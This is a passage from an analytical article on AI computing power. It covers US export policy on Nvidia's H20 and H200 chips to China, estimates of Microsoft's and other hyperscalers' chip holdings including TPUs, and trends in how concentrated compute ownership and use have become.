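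ChinaTalk counts about 2.8 million H100-equivalents across legal, smuggled, rented and Chinese-made chips. The H20s sold in 2024 and early 2025 make up only 8% of that total. Their share would be much higher if ChinaTalk had measured memory bandwidth.

### The debate over H20 and H200 sales

The main arguments for banning the H20 relied on the total number of chips in China rather than Omdia's figures for ByteDance and Tencent. Somala cited an estimate that Nvidia had produced over a million H20s in 2024. IFP added the $16 billion of new orders, which it converted into about 1.3 million more chips. Both argued that the H20's low computing speed was no reason to allow it, because developers now use inference to improve models as well as to run them, for example by generating training data. IFP also argued that Nvidia could use the same manufacturing capacity to make better chips for American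 buyers.

IFP's legal argument concerned a US rule against supplying chips for supercomputers in China. IFP calculated that a cluster of about 2,700 H20s is large enough to count as a supercomputer. Omdia's estimate would have supported this argument, because Tencent would have had to spread 230,000 H20s over at least 85 clusters to stay below the limit.

The US government restricted the H20 in April 2025 but reversed its policy in July, according to Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. Rhodium Group, in *Back to the Future*, describes the reversal as an attempt to keep China dependent on American technology, and doubts that this fits with China's aim of ending that dependence. EMARKETER's *ByteDance, Alibaba told to pause Nvidia chip buys* reports that Chinese authorities soon urged ByteDance, Tencent and others to stop buying Nvidia chips. By December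 2025, IFP reported that China had banned H20 imports.

The debate then moved to the H200, whose computing speed is 6.7 times the H20's. Computing speed had been an argument for allowing the H20, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* and IFP used this difference to argue for keeping the controls. In January 2026, the US government nevertheless issued a rule permitting H200 sales, along with a 25% tariff that CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) describes as effectively an export fee.

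Few of the chips have reached China since then. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* reported that the Chinese government had authorised 400,000 H200s for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but with restrictive conditions. In July, the US official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). In August, Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000.

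*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that US licences are understood to allow each company up to 100,000 H200s, most of which must stay outside mainland China. In November, ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the US had approved sales of several hundred thousand Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese customers, including Tencent.

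Even the small August shipments were significant in computing speed. With 10,000 H200s, each company received the equivalent of 67,000 H20s. If all the chips each company bought in 2024 were H20s, that is 29% of the computing speed it bought that year, and the full 100,000 H200s would provide almost three times as much as it bought that year.

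## What the estimate shows about the concentration of computing power

Omdia's figures support the claim that a few companies bought about half of Nvidia's best chips in 2024. They are much weaker evidence that Microsoft had more computing power than its rivals, because Google in particular relied on chips other than Hoppers.

### The case for concentration

The Financial Times argued that Microsoft's purchases had given it an edge in building the next generation of AI systems. According to the repost by Today in the Markets, demand for Nvidia's most advanced chips had exceeded supply for much of the previous two years. In such a shortage, Microsoft's purchases leave rivals waiting for chips. The article also applied the argument to OpenAI, which had received $13 billion from Microsoft and trained its o1 model on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

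Rivals would also have needed time to catch up. Alistair Speirs, a senior director at Azure, told the newspaper that data centre projects take several years to plan. He also said that good AI infrastructure depends on storage, software and error correction as well as the best chips, so Microsoft's lead in chips may overstate its lead in useful computing power.

Epoch AI's ownership data rest partly on Omdia's figures, according to its *Methodology*. From these data, Epoch AI concluded that many AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, depend almost entirely on five companies for computing power. If those five raised their prices or kept more chips for themselves, most developers would have few other suppliers.

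Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that computing power has also shifted from the public sector to companies. In their dataset of 500 AI supercomputers, companies' share of total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. They consider the distribution of computing power important for policy because computing power drives AI progress and governments can regulate it.

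### Microsoft's share of the Hoppers

Microsoft's share of the Hoppers sold in 2024 could be anywhere from 13% to 35%, depending on the total.

| Total | Chips | Includes H20s? | Microsoft's 485,000 as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six American buyers with published figures | 1.40 million | No | 35% |
| Those six plus ByteDance and Tencent | 1.86 million | Yes | 26% |
| Omdia's twelve largest buyers | over 2 million | Yes | at most 24% |
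| Epoch AI's estimate of all Hoppers sold | 2.7 million | Apparently not | 18% |
| The same estimate plus one million H20s | 3.7 million | Yes | 13% |

The 35% and the 26% are shares of a list of large buyers, so they are weak evidence about the whole market. The 13% is misleading because it counts the slow H20 as a full chip. Measured by computing speed, a million H20s add only about 150,000 H100-equivalents to the total, and Microsoft's share rises to 17%.

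The 18% share is probably too low, because it comes from dividing Omdia's count of Microsoft's chips by Epoch AI's much higher count of all buyers' chips. If Omdia missed some of Microsoft's chips, as Nvidia's figures suggest, its share was higher. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounted for 21% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2024. It then raises each hyperscaler's chip count by 3% to 6%, because the research firm SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5% to 10% less for servers than smaller cloud companies. That gives Microsoft about 22% of the Hoppers sold outside China, or roughly 590,000 chips.

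The case for concentration among several companies depends less on these choices. The five hyperscalers' 1.2 million chips are 44% of Epoch AI's total, even though Omdia probably undercounted them. Adding xAI and Tesla's chips and the 197,000 GPUs that CoreWeave disclosed raises the share to 59%. Nvidia's figure of 1.3 million Hoppers for the top four US cloud providers, which excludes Meta, is 48% of the same total.

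### AMD's chips and custom chips

Counting AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's cuts Microsoft's lead over Meta from a ratio of 2.2 to about 1.5. Omdia estimated that Meta bought 173,000 of AMD's MI300 chips in 2024 and Microsoft 96,000. *Some stats on AMD vs NVDA AI processors*, a forum repost of an article in The Register, puts Microsoft's total at about 581,000 GPUs, one in six of them made by AMD, and gives AMD a 43% share at Meta.

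This comparison treats an MI300 as equal to a Hopper. Pilz and colleagues note that AMD's MI300X has a higher theoretical speed than the H100, but that SemiAnalysis judged it less useful for large-scale training because of its software. Microsoft's lead over Meta would be about 1.7 to 1 if an AMD chip counted as half a Hopper, and Microsoft stays ahead under any reasonable conversion.

The Hopper estimate excludes custom chips, which companies design for their own data centres. The Financial Times reported that Google and Meta each deployed about 1.5 million of their own chips in 2024, Amazon about 1.3 million and Microsoft only about 200,000. Simply adding these to the GPU counts would move Microsoft from first to last among the four companies.

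| Company | Hoppers | AMD chips | Custom chips | Sum of unlike chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 224,000 | 173,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,897,000 |
| Google | 169,000 | no figure | 1,500,000 | 1,669,000 |
| Amazon | 196,000 | no figure | 1,300,000 | 1,496,000 |
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 96,000 | 200,000 | 781,000 |

The sums in the last column mean very little, because most custom chips of the time were much slower than a Hopper. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI cited a SemiAnalysis report that Google had deployed "millions" of its TPUs by September of that year. Epoch AI estimated from their electricity use that together they were equivalent to about 650,000 H100s. Pilz and colleagues think Google had made at least four million TPUs by the end of 2024, though they call the public data severely limited. If Google had deployed between two and four million, the average TPU was equivalent to between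 0.16 and 0.33 of an H100.

At those rates, Google's 1.5 million new TPUs would be equivalent to between 240,000 and 490,000 H100s. Adding its Hoppers brings the total to between 410,000 and 660,000, compared with Microsoft's 581,000 GPUs. Google's total could be higher, since the TPUs it deployed in 2024 were probably faster than the average of its older ones. Google may therefore have added as much computing power as Microsoft that year, despite buying about a third as many Hoppers.

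Google's spending also suggests that its TPUs were important. In a press release carried in ShareCG's *Omdia*, Omdia used the revenue targets of Broadcom, which helps produce TPUs, to estimate that the TPUs were worth $6 billion to $9 billion in 2024. At Epoch AI's central price, Google's 169,000 Hoppers would have cost $4.8 billion. But Omdia's estimate includes a substantial number of Meta's chips, so Google's own spending on TPUs may have been closer to its spending on Hoppers.

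The counts for the other companies are less reliable. Pilz and colleagues found no trustworthy public totals for the custom chips of Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Epoch AI leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's custom chips because they produce far fewer than Google and Amazon. That is hard to reconcile with the report that Meta deployed as many custom chips as Google in 2024. The newspaper also counted Hoppers when companies bought them but custom chips when companies deployed them, and companies can deploy chips months after buying them.

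Counting custom chips weakens the case that Microsoft led, but it also makes computing power look more concentrated, because the largest owners of custom chips are also among Nvidia's largest customers. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers own around 60% of the computing power of all Nvidia's AI chips. Their share rises to about 71% when it includes custom chips and other makers' chips.

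### Purchases and total stock

A company's computing power also includes chips from earlier years. Omdia estimates that in 2023 Microsoft and Meta each bought about 150,000 H100s, and Google about 50,000. Over the two years, Microsoft bought about 635,000 Hoppers and Meta about 374,000, a ratio of 1.7 to 1, which falls to 1.3 to 1 when AMD's chips are included. Microsoft's lead over Google in Hoppers remains 2.9 to 1, but this excludes the TPUs that Google had been building for about a decade.

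One year's purchases are still a reasonable guide to the stock when sales grow this fast. About three quarters of the Hoppers Microsoft bought in 2023 and 2024 were bought in 2024. But the same growth soon makes the figures outdated. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents. Microsoft's 485,000 Hoppers were therefore about 7% of the world's stock at the end of 2024 and just over 2% a year later.

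The difference between purchases and stock matters for how Pilz and colleagues used such figures. They had built their dataset of supercomputers mainly from public announcements. To estimate what proportion of each company's chips it covered, they compared the chips in it with public estimates of what each company owned at the end of 2024.

| Company | Public estimate of chips | Chips in the dataset | Share covered |
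|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 350,000 | 149,000 | 43% |
| Microsoft | 475,000 to 855,000 | 118,000 | 14% to 25% |
| Google | 170,000 | 8,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 200,000 | none | 0% |
| ByteDance | 310,000 | 8,000 | 3% |
| Tencent | 230,000 | none | 0% |

The estimates for Google, Amazon and Tencent match Omdia's after rounding and cover only purchases in 2024. Meta's 350,000 is the total number of H100s it planned to own. Pilz and colleagues calculated Microsoft's figure by applying its estimated 19% share of Nvidia's revenue to total H100 shipments of 2.5 to 4.5 million, rather than using Omdia's figure. The two Chinese companies' figures probably consist mostly of H20s.

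These inconsistencies barely change the overall result. Pilz and colleagues found that their dataset covered 14% to 16% of the companies' chips, including those of Apple and CoreWeave. If Google and Amazon had a third more chips than the table shows, the result would be 13% to 15%. The researchers describe the check as approximate and warn that the public estimates cannot be verified. Ranking the companies requires more accurate estimates. Public announcements alone are not enough either, since a dataset that covers 43% of Meta's chips and 5% of Google's would put Meta far ahead.

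### Owners and users

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power. Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the cloud company that provides them, according to its *FAQ*, so a ranking of owners can look very different from a ranking of users.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses OpenAI's disclosures of its electricity capacity to estimate that OpenAI used the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later, an increase of about 283,000. Even if all of that increase came from Microsoft's new Hoppers, about 200,000 of the 485,000 were left for Microsoft's own products, other customers or data centres that were not yet running.

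This estimate probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Azure customers. Epoch AI thinks including them might raise OpenAI's total by around 25%, and by 50% at most. OpenAI gets a share of the revenue from these chips but doesn't control them, so they are of little use for training its new models.

Microsoft's purchases very likely helped OpenAI, but the evidence that they gave it a lasting edge is weak. Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025 were 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI and 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, with uncertainty ranges that overlap substantially. By then OpenAI was also renting from Oracle and CoreWeave. Microsoft was the largest buyer, but the largest known supercomputer in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips on one site, according to Pilz and colleagues.

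Microsoft also rents chips, which a count of its purchases would leave out. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Neocloud Deals Cross $60 Billion in AI Spending Frenzy* (2025) reported that Microsoft had committed more than $60 billion to neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. About $23 billion of this was for the British company Nscale, which was to give Microsoft access to about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Epoch AI counts a Blackwell chip in one large data centre as about 2.5 H100s. At that rate, the Nscale deal alone would provide slightly more computing speed than all the Hoppers Omdia estimates Microsoft bought in 2024.

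Renting spreads access to computing power, but developers still depend on a few owners. The large developers have reduced their dependence on any single owner. Anthropic, which already rented from Amazon and Google, added CoreWeave in April 2026 and then agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, from xAI. OpenAI signed cloud deals with Google in 2025 and Amazon in 2026. Most of these suppliers are hyperscalers, and a smaller developer would have less bargaining power with them.

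Computing power was less concentrated among AI developers than among chip owners at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's total. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the chips in operation. Their share is likely to grow, because OpenAI's computing power has quadrupled each year while the world's has roughly tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies' combined share started at 20% and grew by a third each year, it would reach about 80% within five years.

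### The latest ownership data

The most complete ownership estimates, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), rank Google first, with the equivalent of about five million H100s at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total. Press coverage of the same data, reposted by longform.social, gives figures for the other four hyperscalers. The shares below assume a world total of 20 million H100 equivalents.

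| Owner | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 12% to 13% |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |

Google's lead comes from its TPUs, which account for almost four million of its H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts the range for the TPUs at 3.1 to 4.5 million, and even the low end would leave Google ahead of the central estimate for Microsoft. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the total, not counting smuggled or rented chips.

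Epoch AI's estimates don't independently confirm Omdia's figures, because Epoch AI used those figures to divide Nvidia's sales among the hyperscalers. Omdia's estimate was Epoch AI's only analyst figure for Oracle in 2024. The TPU estimates come from other evidence, so Google's first place doesn't depend on Omdia. Measuring in H100-equivalents favours some chips over others because it ignores memory and software. Epoch AI considers the measure most accurate for training.

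Ownership of computing power has become more concentrated since Omdia's estimate. Epoch AI calculates that the five hyperscalers' combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. An earlier version of its analysis showed a rise from about 60% to two thirds, so the increase is more certain than the exact figures.

Nvidia's sales in 2026 were more evenly divided. In the quarter to July, hyperscalers provided $48.7 billion of its data centre revenue and other customers $40.3 billion, according to S&P Global (2026). secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports $60.1 billion and $47.5 billion for the quarter to October. Hyperscalers' share was therefore 55% in the quarter to July and 56% in the quarter to October.

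Nvidia presents its customer mix as evidence that it depends less on a few large companies. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that customers other than hyperscalers would make up roughly half of the data centre business (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from…*). These customers' spending grew by 138% over the year to July, compared with 102% for hyperscalers, but hyperscalers' spending grew faster from July to October, by 23% compared with 18%.

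The longer trend is unclear. Reported growth rates imply that hyperscalers' share was about 59% in the quarter to July 2025 and 69% in the quarter to October 2025, but Nvidia put it at slightly over 50% in the quarter to January 2026. Either hyperscalers' purchases vary greatly from quarter to quarter or Nvidia has changed which customers it counts as hyperscalers.

Chen (2026), in *Chart*, also cautions against simply concluding that Nvidia's customer base is broadening. Nvidia's split between hyperscalers and other customers covers only its own products, so it misses the growth of Google's TPUs and Amazon's custom chips. It also classifies sales by who buys the chips. Neoclouds presumably count as other customers, but Microsoft rents from Nscale and Meta rents from CoreWeave, so hyperscalers use some of the chips that Nvidia sells to everyone else.
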